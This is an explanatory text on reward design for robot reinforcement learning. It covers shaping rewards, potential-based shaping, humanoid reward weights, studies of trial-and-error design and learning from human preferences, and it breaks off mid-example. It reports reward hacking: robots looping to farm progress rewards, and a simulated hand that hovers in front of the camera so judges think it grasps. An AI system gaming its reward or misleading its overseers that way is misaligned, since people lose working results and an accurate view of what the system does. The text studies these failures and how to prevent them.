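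The same paper then asks how large the disagreement can get. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and the real world can't disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. The paper's exact formula is slightly more generous. With an error of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it limits the disagreement to about 0.8, when the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 50 out of 100. These are worst cases, and like the theorem about rewards they assume finitely many states, but they show why a small error per step can matter so much in a long task.

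A world model that predicts well over short periods may still be unsuitable for training a policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found some evidence of this with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The ranking of learned simulators by prediction error one and eight steps ahead was partly the reverse of their ranking by how well the resulting policies walked. Every simulator the researchers trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. They tested the policies in a separate, hand-built physics model, not on a real robot. Their planned tests of which checks predict a good policy were inconclusive.

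Simulator faults can also make good behaviour score badly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that put a can down correctly. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one simulation step, although no part of the robot was touching it, and the test recorded a failure. If this happened during training, the algorithm would learn to avoid a good way of placing the can.

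### Bad reward or poor training?

An agent can behave in an unwanted way even when the reward doesn't favour that behaviour. Jueng (2026) demonstrates this in *Q-Learning Lab* with a teaching program in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives +10. The nearest pit is four steps away and normally gives −10. Reaching either one ends the attempt, every other step gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

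Jueng changed the reward for the pit to +5, and in all ten training runs the agent learned to walk into it. This looks like reward hacking, but the pit isn't the best choice even with the new reward:

- Return from the goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.60 = 6.38
- Return from the pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.29 = 4.00

(The amounts subtracted are the discounted penalties for the steps on the way.) The agent had explored too little. It kept falling into the pit, which ended the attempt before it could discover the goal.

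With +20 for the pit, the agent again walked into it in all ten runs. This time, walking into the pit is the best possible behaviour under the reward, with a return of 16.86. It becomes the best choice once the pit reward exceeds about 7.77. Better exploration would teach the agent to avoid the pit at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent more certain to choose it.

The reward contributes to the problem when the pit gives +5, since the same algorithm finds the goal when the pit gives −10. Still, the distinction is useful and easy to miss. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

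On a small grid, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned. This isn't possible for a robot in a living room, but engineers can use the reward function to score a demonstration of the behaviour they want, then compare that with the trained robot's score. For the tidying robot, a demonstration would score 5.0. If the trained robot puts away two items and stops, it scores 2.0, so it has failed to learn a behaviour that scores higher. If it pushes everything under the sofa, it scores 8.5, and more training won't make it go back to using the cupboard because the reward function scores that lower.

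### Is this only careless design?

Sloppy engineering might explain all of this. "Out of the camera's view" is obviously a poor definition of tidy. Popov and colleagues' robot arm flipped its Lego brick because of a wrong reference point, and Pan and colleagues made their proxies faulty on purpose. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that some care has usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the behaviour in most known examples as unintended but benign.

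Careful reward design surely prevents many of these failures, though none of these works measures how many. But preventing all of them is hard. If the engineers reward the robot for each item in the cupboard, it may throw them in. A penalty for breakage requires a way to detect it and a weight that balances it against speed, and it would not stop the robot from putting a wet towel on top of clean shirts, since nothing breaks. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about autonomous cars, whose reward would have to combine arrival time, comfort, traffic law and other things that are hard to measure and weigh. They add that reward hacking can occur even after considerable work on the reward, although their evidence for this comes from content recommendation systems, not robots.

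The highway experiment answers the objection better. Engineers who tested the reward for average speed with a small network would have seen the car merge properly, and could reasonably have approved the reward. The fault appeared only when a larger network found a policy that the smaller one had missed. Experts can also be wrong about what is possible, like the two teams who believed that no robot could move without using its feet. To rule out every such surprise, designers would have to foresee all the behaviours that training might discover, including those that require a larger network or a longer training run.

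## When does reward for partial progress mislead a robot?

Rewarding a robot only for finishing the whole job avoids rewarding the wrong intermediate step, but a robot that starts with random movements may never finish. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row and the robot has four options each time. Choosing at random, it would succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). At 30 seconds per attempt, it would practise day and night for about a year, on average, before receiving its first reward. Until then every attempt scores 0, so the learning algorithm has no way to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

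Animal trainers have the same difficulty. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then only for picking them up. Engineers borrowed the idea and the name. A shaping reward is extra reward for partial progress, added to make a task learnable. If each of the ten correct choices earned a reward, the robot would typically find the first one within a few attempts and could build on it.

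A dog trainer stops rewarding the early steps once the dog has mastered them, but a reward function that never changes keeps rewarding them. A robot may then collect the reward for the same bit of progress again and again.

### The bicycle and the Lego robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. As a result, it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest of each circle. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain size are very stable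 on a bicycle, so circling probably also helped it avoid falling.

In Klassen's simplified example, each step earns −1, a step towards the goal earns an extra 3, and the final step into the goal earns 100, without discounting. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can earn more than 100 by repeating them enough times.

A physical robot got into a similar loop a few years after the bicycle. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a robot built from a Lego kit and gave it two tasks, with differing results. Later summaries describe what went wrong in one task, where the robot earned reward for staying on a marked path. It could drive forward, turn left or turn right, so it seemed bound to follow the path. But by alternating two combinations of these actions it could zigzag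 slowly backwards, and it learned to drive along the first, straight stretch over and over. The robot had too few sensors for a reward based on its position, so the remedy was an additional reward for choosing to move forward.

The bicycle was rewarded for progress but not penalised for losing it, while the Lego robot's reward did not measure progress along the path at all. In both cases, the learner could go back and collect the same reward again.

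### How large must the final bonus be?

Suppose that a robot stands 2 m from its goal and moves 1 m per step. It earns +1 for each metre gained, nothing for retreating, and a bonus G on arrival, which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal returns

1 + 0.9 × (1 + G) = 1.9 + 0.9G

The robot can also step forward, step back, and repeat this for ever. It then earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which returns

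1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Pacing is therefore the better policy whenever G is below about 3.74. With a bonus of 3, the best policy never reaches the goal, even though an engineer might think three times the reward for a metre generous. If the robot started further away, it would do best to walk up to the last metre and pace there, which could look as if it had almost learned the task.

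A larger bonus solves the problem here, but the size needed depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, pacing earns a return of about 50.3, and the bonus has to exceed 48.7. Without discounting or a time limit, no bonus is large enough.

Penalising retreat works better. If the robot loses 1 for each metre it moves back, pacing back and forth returns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … ≈ 0.53, which is less than it earns by arriving, even without a bonus. Pacing still earns slightly more than zero because each loss comes one step after the matching gain and is therefore discounted more.

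### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that takes discounting into account. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

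to the original reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Any policy that is best with the shaping reward is also best without it, and the reverse.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as in any telescoping sum. If the attempt goes on indefinitely, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends on where the robot started, which its actions can't change. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank. For the same reason, as Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly the best with shaping is also nearly the best without it.

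For the pacing robot, the natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −2 at the start, −1 one metre closer and 0 at the goal. The shaping rewards for two steps are:

| Behaviour, starting at 2 m | First step | Second step | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, then back | 1.1 | −0.8 | 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38 |
| Stand still twice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 |
| Forward twice, to the goal | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 + 0.90 = 2.00 |

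The round trip earns the same as standing still, because both start and end at 2 m. If the robot paces or stands still for ever, its shaping rewards add up to 2.00, the same as for walking to the goal. The three behaviours now differ only in the bonus, so arriving is best for any G above zero.

Potential-based shaping is one of the few changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all policies, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires of a safe proxy. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Other kinds may still be harmless for a particular task, but Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping failures to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

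### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Klassen points out that the ideal choice is the best return the robot can still obtain from each state. If the only original reward is a bonus of 10 on arrival, the best possible return is 10 from 1 m away and 9 from 2 m away. With these numbers as potentials, a step forward from 2 m earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, while standing still there earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. The robot immediately scores 0 for every correct move and less for every mistake, so the credit assignment problem disappears.

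Anyone who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so engineers have to estimate them. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, losing 1 point per step, and about one move in five goes the wrong way. Ng and colleagues estimated the return from each square as minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for wasted moves. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the estimate also depended on how many it already had. Using estimates like these as potentials made learning faster.

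Many learning algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state, starting from some initial values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an algorithm makes the same updates whether it uses potential-based shaping or starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

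In the laundry-folding system π\*0.6, the value function plays much the same role as a potential, but it is learned in training rather than estimated by an engineer. An action that reduces the predicted number of remaining steps from 50 to 48 scores −1 + 2 = +1, which is better than expected. Amin and colleagues use this score to tag the action and do not add it to the reward.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

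Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's faults along with its merits. For the tidying robot with the camera, it would change the returns for the sofa and the cupboard by the same amount, so the sofa would still have the higher return. Good shaping might only help the robot learn to choose the sofa sooner.

The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Suppose that the goal is behind a wall and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. A robot at the wall has to move away from the goal to get around the wall, and its first step back, from 1 m to 2 m from the goal, reduces its reward by 0.8. The detour is still the best policy, but an algorithm that explores too little may learn to stay at the wall. In that case the training is at fault, as it was when Jueng's agent chose the +5 pit.

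Shaping can also mislead a robot when an attempt ends early, because the term left after the cancellation, γⁿΦ(sₙ), can still be large. Suppose an engineer wants positive numbers and sets the potential to 10 minus the distance, so that it is 8 at the start. Standing still there earns 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8 per step, or −8 in total after discounting. If the robot falls over at once and this ends the attempt, it loses only 0.8. The shaping reward has made falling worth 7.2 more than standing still, although the original reward is the same for both. Engineers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, however it ends. The fall then earns 0 − 8 = −8, the same as standing still. Klassen's slides state this condition for tasks without discounting, but discounted attempts that can end early need it too because of the leftover term.

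Finally, the program must be able to calculate the potential. With a potential based on distance along the path, the Lego robot would have gained no net reward from its loop, but its sensors could not measure that distance.

### Robots rewarded at every step

Much of the reward engineers give robots is not potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on training a humanoid, compares two ways of rewarding a robot for matching a target. The direct version gives the robot its score Φ at every step, while the potential-based version rewards it for improving that score.

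The direct version, which rewards closeness to the goal at every step, can be risky when finishing the task ends the rewards. Suppose a robot 2 m from its goal receives 2 minus its remaining distance at each step, plus a bonus G for arriving, with later rewards discounted by 0.9 per step. It can move to 1 m from the goal and stay there, earning 1 per step for a return of 10. Going to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × (2 + G) = 2.8 + 0.9G, so the bonus must exceed 8 to make arriving worthwhile. A robot footballer with an extra reward for touching the ball might similarly learn to keep touching it instead of shooting.

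The direct form makes more sense for a robot that should keep walking at a certain speed, since there is no finish to delay and matching the speed is the task itself. Engineers usually combine many such terms in the reward for a walking robot, and each combination can contain its own loophole. Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for software that trains simulated robots, gives an example with Jetbots, small wheeled robots that should drive in a commanded direction. The reward combines forward speed with alignment, which runs from 1 when the robot faces the commanded direction to −1 when it faces the opposite way. The tutorial multiplies the two because adding them would reward a robot for driving forward or for being aligned, even if it didn't do both.

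Training became faster, but the Jetbots learned to drive in reverse when the command pointed behind them. A robot reversing at speed 1 has a forward speed of −1 and an alignment of −1, and multiplying them gives a reward of +1, the same as for driving forward in the right direction. According to the tutorial, this may be acceptable, since the robot goes where the command points. It would be a fault if the camera were at the front and the robot needed to see where it was going.

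Neither the humanoid paper nor the tutorial shows how common such rewards are across robotics, but Popov and colleagues were already using them in 2017 to train an arm to stack bricks.

Developers can sometimes avoid rewarding partial progress by first training the robot to copy people. If the robot then succeeds in one attempt out of five, ten attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time, so the algorithm can learn from a reward for success alone. The robot gets no reward for pacing or hovering near the goal, but someone has to prepare a starting policy good enough to succeed occasionally.

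## How do engineers choose a reward, and where do they go wrong?

The reward for a walking robot often has a dozen or more terms. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sixteen for a small humanoid. At each step, the training program multiplies each term by its weight and adds up the results.

| What the program measures | Weight | What the term encourages or discourages |
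|---|---|---|
| Match with the commanded speed | +2.0 | Encourages walking as told |
| Match with the commanded turning rate | +1.0 | Encourages turning as told |
| Rhythm of the steps | +0.75 | Encourages a regular gait |
| Foot clearance | +1.0 | Encourages lifting the feet |
| Change in motor commands since the last step | −0.15 | Discourages trembling and jerking |
| Size of motor commands | −0.125 | Discourages exaggerated movements |
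| Rocking of the body | −2.0 | Discourages swaying |
| Tilt of the body | −5.0 | Discourages leaning |
| Tilt of the feet | −5.0 | Discourages walking on toes or edges |
| Sliding of a foot on the ground | −2.0 | Discourages skating |
| Joint torque | −0.002 | Discourages straining the motors |
| Joint speed | −0.002 | Discourages flailing |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000025 | Discourages jolts |
| Distance from the default pose | −0.125 | Discourages contorted postures |
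| Joints at their limits | −10 | Discourages pushing a joint against its stop |
| Contact by the arms, body or head | −10 | Discourages falling and crawling |

The reasons in the right-hand column follow from the formulas. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) gives similar reasons for many of the same terms on another humanoid, such as a torque penalty to save energy and an acceleration penalty to keep movements smooth.

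A weight means little by itself because the reward terms have different units. Together, the weights determine how much a gain in one term can offset a penalty in another. Suppose the humanoid is walking 0.5 m/s too slowly and could reduce the error to 0.1 m/s by sliding one foot at 0.2 m/s. The speed term, 2e^(−error), would rise from 1.21 to 1.81, a gain of 0.60. The slip penalty would be 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.40, so sliding would increase the total reward unless it made other penalties worse. A slip weight above 3 would remove this advantage, but a very high one might teach the robot to keep its feet still.

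Teams give very different weights to the penalty for foot sliding. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) multiplies the square of a sliding foot's speed by −0.2, while *HuB* (2025), which trains humanoids to hold extreme balancing poses, uses −30. Slipping matters more in a one-legged pose than in ordinary walking, and the other penalties in *HuB* are also large, so neither weight is simply right or wrong.

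The speed term is hard to use outside a simulator. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) point out that a real humanoid can't measure its body's speed without external cameras or a carefully calibrated estimate. To train on the robot itself, they propose a reward that needs only the robot's onboard motion sensor.

### Penalties for problems that engineers noticed

Published reward tables rarely show which problem led to which penalty. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) does show this, for an 89 cm tall robot version of the Disney snowman with a heavy head on a slim neck. The neck motors often overheated in early experiments, so the researchers added a temperature model to the simulator and a penalty for heating up too fast. The permitted rate of heating shrinks to zero as a motor approaches its maximum temperature, so the penalty starts before the motor is too hot.

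Olaf's footsteps were also too loud for the character. The researchers penalised sudden changes in the vertical speed of its feet, and they report that this noticeably reduced the noise. They capped the penalty because the simulator can produce huge jumps in speed when a foot touches the ground, which could disrupt learning. Because of the cap, stomping harder adds no further penalty beyond a certain point. Another penalty discourages the robot from knocking its snowball feet together.

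### Train, watch, adjust

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe how engineers usually choose a reward. An engineer writes a candidate reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and watches what it does. If the behaviour is wrong, the engineer changes the reward and trains again.

Engineers make some corrections outside the reward. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle in which developers test the real robot, fix the faults this reveals in the simulator, and retrain. The team, from an Amazon robotics laboratory, also set the commanded speed to zero in a fifth of training cases, without changing the reward, so that the robot would learn to stand still instead of stepping on the spot.

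Seo and colleagues write that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. They used fewer than ten and trained walking policies in 15 minutes on one graphics card. Faster training lets engineers try more rewards in a day, but they still have to work out which behaviours to look for.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the past year, half of whom had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two had used trial and error. Fifteen had started from somebody else's reward function, and only ten had started by specifying a performance objective. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

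Seven of the 24 respondents had noticed reward hacking. Few other counts like this exist, but the sample is small and the respondents volunteered. They came from two universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies, and the published answers don't separate these groups. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how companies design rewards for robots they sell, including whether a safety team reviews the weights or how many versions engineers discard.

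### A reward can suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues then tested how trial and error affects the rewards people design. They used a small simulated game called Hungry Thirsty, in which food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The intended goal is for the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

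A reward function for this game has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 5,196 such functions, leaving out some that obviously favoured drinking for ever. They trained ten agents with each function and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the experiment.

Which rewards worked best depended heavily on the learning settings. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings of the rewards, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward produced an average of about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

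The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a reward works well with the algorithm and settings used to choose it but badly with others. Overfitting explains only part of the effect, because changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best. This other explanation doesn't apply to the learning rate.

Switching between four learning algorithms had a similar effect on 107 rewards that human experts had written. In five of the six comparisons between pairs of algorithms, the rankings of the rewards had little or no relation. With one reward, agents trained with an algorithm called DDQN averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, while those trained with another, A2C, averaged 107. The researchers had picked this case for its extreme difference, and when they ran it 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

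### Thirty experts and a simple game

The human experts were 30 people from four US universities, mostly doctoral students. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to count as an expert, which is a fairly low bar. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game, and could earn a bonus if the resulting agent was among the ten best.

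The simplest correct reward gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants shaped their reward. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the intended goal. When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when the two were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout.

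To look for overfitting, the researchers studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They retrained agents with every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward that, with at least one algorithm, did clearly better than the one they submitted. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

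The 68% calls for caution because it leaves out eight of the 30 participants, and because a reward could fail the test by doing worse with just one of three algorithms, possibly one its designer hadn't chosen. The 53% is stronger evidence of bad design because it concerns the best possible policy and doesn't depend on how well an algorithm learns.

### Why judging single steps misleads

Most participants (83%) chose their reward values by asking how good each situation was. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry or only thirsty is in between. One participant gave 1.0 for neither, 0.5 for only one, and −0.05 for both.

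Each number looks sensible, but the algorithm adds them up. Suppose, for simplicity, that thirst always returns 12 steps after the agent leaves the water. If the food is nine steps away, a round trip earns:

- nine steps hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.5 = 4.5
- three steps eating: 3 × 1.0 = 3.0
- nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −0.05 = −0.45

The total is 7.05 in 21 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step, or 10.5 in the same time, without eating. If the food is only three steps away, an agent that makes the trip earns 1.5 + 9.0 − 0.15 = 10.35 in 15 steps, compared with 7.5 for staying. The same reward therefore works in one layout and fails in the other, as Booth and colleagues found for this participant. An engineer who tested only the easy layout would see an agent that eats and drinks properly.

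Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits each situation. The study covers a single toy game, and robot engineers have more time and can use video and hardware tests. But they must add up many more reward terms, and they usually have no exact measure of the intended goal to check the reward against.

### Checking a reward before training

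Engineers can find some faults in a reward without training a robot on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Result in the papers |
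|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping that could change the best policy? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely gave a guarantee that it was safe |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Has the agent learned a loophole? | One case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
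| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did trial and error produce it? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors explained their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the reward or task? | 9 of 10 did |

The second check takes only simple arithmetic. One paper introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained. It deducted up to 0.00002 for collision damage and up to 2 each for driving onto the pavement or into the wrong lane. The time limit was the time a car would need to cover the route at 10 km/h. Knox and colleagues calculated the returns for a fast trip, a crash and a parked car on a 1 km route. The same formula also gives returns for two slow trips:

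| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Arrives safely at 60 km/h | 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 |
| Arrives safely at 20 km/h | 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 |
| Crashes halfway at 60 km/h | 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 |
| Drives safely at 5 km/h and runs out of time halfway | 500 + 0.25 = 500.25 |
| Stays parked | 0 |

The crash earns 0.75 more than the very slow trip because the reward for speed outweighs the penalties. Arriving safely still earns twice as much as crashing, so this doesn't mean that training would teach the car to crash. The fault matters when the car can't be sure of arriving safely, for example in fog. A cautious driver might then stay at home, but under this reward even a certain crash halfway earns more than not leaving.

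The third check finds the crash rate above which a reward favours staying parked over driving. For the strictest of the nine rewards, that rate was about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the rate at which drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash in the United States. For the CARLA reward to require driving even as safe as those teenagers', its crash penalty would have to cancel the reward from about 2,000 km of driving, or roughly 2 million points.

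Such a large penalty could teach a beginner policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that grows to its full size as the driving improves. Seo and colleagues similarly raise the penalty weights as their humanoids stay upright for longer. Engineers must also check that the training software keeps the full penalty, because some programs limit every reward to a fixed range, so −1,000,000 may count as −1.

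The papers in the review date from 2017 to 2020, and one was about a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road safety. Later rewards may be better, although *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to their design. The checks apply equally well to a humanoid robot. For example, an engineer could compare the return when the robot falls onto someone halfway through a task with the return when it stops and waits.

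### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over part of the trial and error. In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues presented Eureka, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 read a simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote several reward functions as short programs. The system trained a policy with each one and scored the results on a separate measure of task performance. GPT-4 then used a summary of the training to write a new batch. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, mostly with robots.

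Eureka tested its candidate rewards with a fixed learning algorithm, so the ones it chose could be overfitted to that algorithm, as Booth and colleagues describe. It also chose between them using the separate measure. If that measure counts only distance, Eureka could choose a reward that teaches a humanoid to slide on its hips. Participants in Booth's study tried about four rewards each, while an automated system can try dozens, so it has more chances to find one that scores well on a faulty measure.

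Newer language models may well write better rewards than GPT-4 did, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. The comparison between a crash and a parked car takes a few minutes and works just as well on a machine-written reward.

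## Does it help to let people judge the robot?

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that got a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, though not elegantly. The robot learned a more graceful flip from a person who watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

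People can also praise or scold a robot while it acts, for example by pressing a button, and the program treats each response as a reward. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes a framework for this kind of training, called TAMER. Praise takes little effort to give, but someone has to watch the robot practise. When people choose between clips instead, a reward model learns from a small sample of their choices and then scores the rest of the practice.

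### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method behind the backflip. The robot practises, and the program sends pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, to a human judge. The judge picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. The reward model gives every step in a clip a number, and R is the total for the clip. The model's predicted probability that the judge will prefer clip A to clip B is

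P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 1, the predicted probability that the judge picks A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%. With equal totals it is 50%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the judge picks B, training lowers the scores of clips like A and raises those of clips like B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that judges answer at random one time in ten, which reduces the 88% to 84%.

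The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so if the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change any predicted choice. Adding it does no harm if every attempt also lasts equally long, but otherwise it could reward the robot for putting off the finish. Christiano and colleagues did make all their attempts the same length, but they did so because ending an attempt when the robot falls over would reveal part of the task.

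On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human choices were nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Judges took three to five seconds per choice, so all 700 took less than an hour. The evidence is limited because the researchers did only one run per task with human judges, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the tasks.

The judges also followed written instructions. For the one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to consider height only if the two were roughly tied. A judge who followed this rule would prefer a robot that slid along on its side to one that stood upright. The instructions were reasonable in an experiment about recovering a known reward, but someone still had to decide what counted as good. With a four-legged robot, the instructions put standing upright first, and the human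 choices then worked better than choices a computer made from the true reward.

### A hand in front of the camera

In the best-known failure of this method, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues add that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand closed around it.

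Hovering is also much easier to learn than gripping. If judges approve of both equally, the reward model gives both a high score, and the robot earns no extra reward for learning the harder movement. Some clips happened to show the hand in front of the object, judges preferred them, and training made that position more common. This explanation doesn't require the robot to represent the judge, although Dharna and colleagues write of a model that learns to "deceptively shape" what a person sees.

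The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth, and OpenAI reports that this solved the problem. The judges presumably knew what a grasp was but lacked the information to recognise one. More judges, or more careful ones, would have made the same mistake from the same angle. The lines would not help with a fault that depth does not reveal, such as a grip too weak to hold the object. A second camera might not reveal a weak grip either, but making the robot lift the object and hold it for a few seconds would.

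The case is well sourced, since the account comes from the researchers and includes an animation, but the account is very short. Christiano and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the case, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or the success rate after the fix.

### Encouragement before success

Learning algorithms usually treat a reward as a judgement of what the robot has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people use rewards this way. In the experiment, 18 people taught Sophie, a virtual robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. They could not tell Sophie what to do. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards.

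On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the praise was not just a response to her improvement, as the researchers had first thought. Some participants said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that Sophie did not react visibly to criticism, so people may have concluded that it had no effect.

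Fifteen of the 18 participants also gave positive rewards to the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to suggest that Sophie pick it up. The algorithm could not treat a reward as a suggestion and applied it to her last action instead. If she had just put down the eggs, it reinforced putting down the eggs.

Despite these habits, all but one of the participants taught Sophie the task. Many stopped rewarding particular objects when they noticed that this made no difference, and participants gave more rewards per action as they saw Sophie learn. The experiment was small, and its participants had more experience with machine learning than the general public, but it shows that an engineer can't assume that +1 from a person means "that was right".

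### Praise that a robot can farm

Suppose someone is teaching a robot to put a cup on a shelf, and each of her responses seems sensible. She gives +1 when it picks up the cup, +1 when it carries the cup to the shelf, and −1 when it takes the cup back to the table. Putting the cup on the shelf earns another +1 and ends the attempt.

- Pick up, carry, put on the shelf: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
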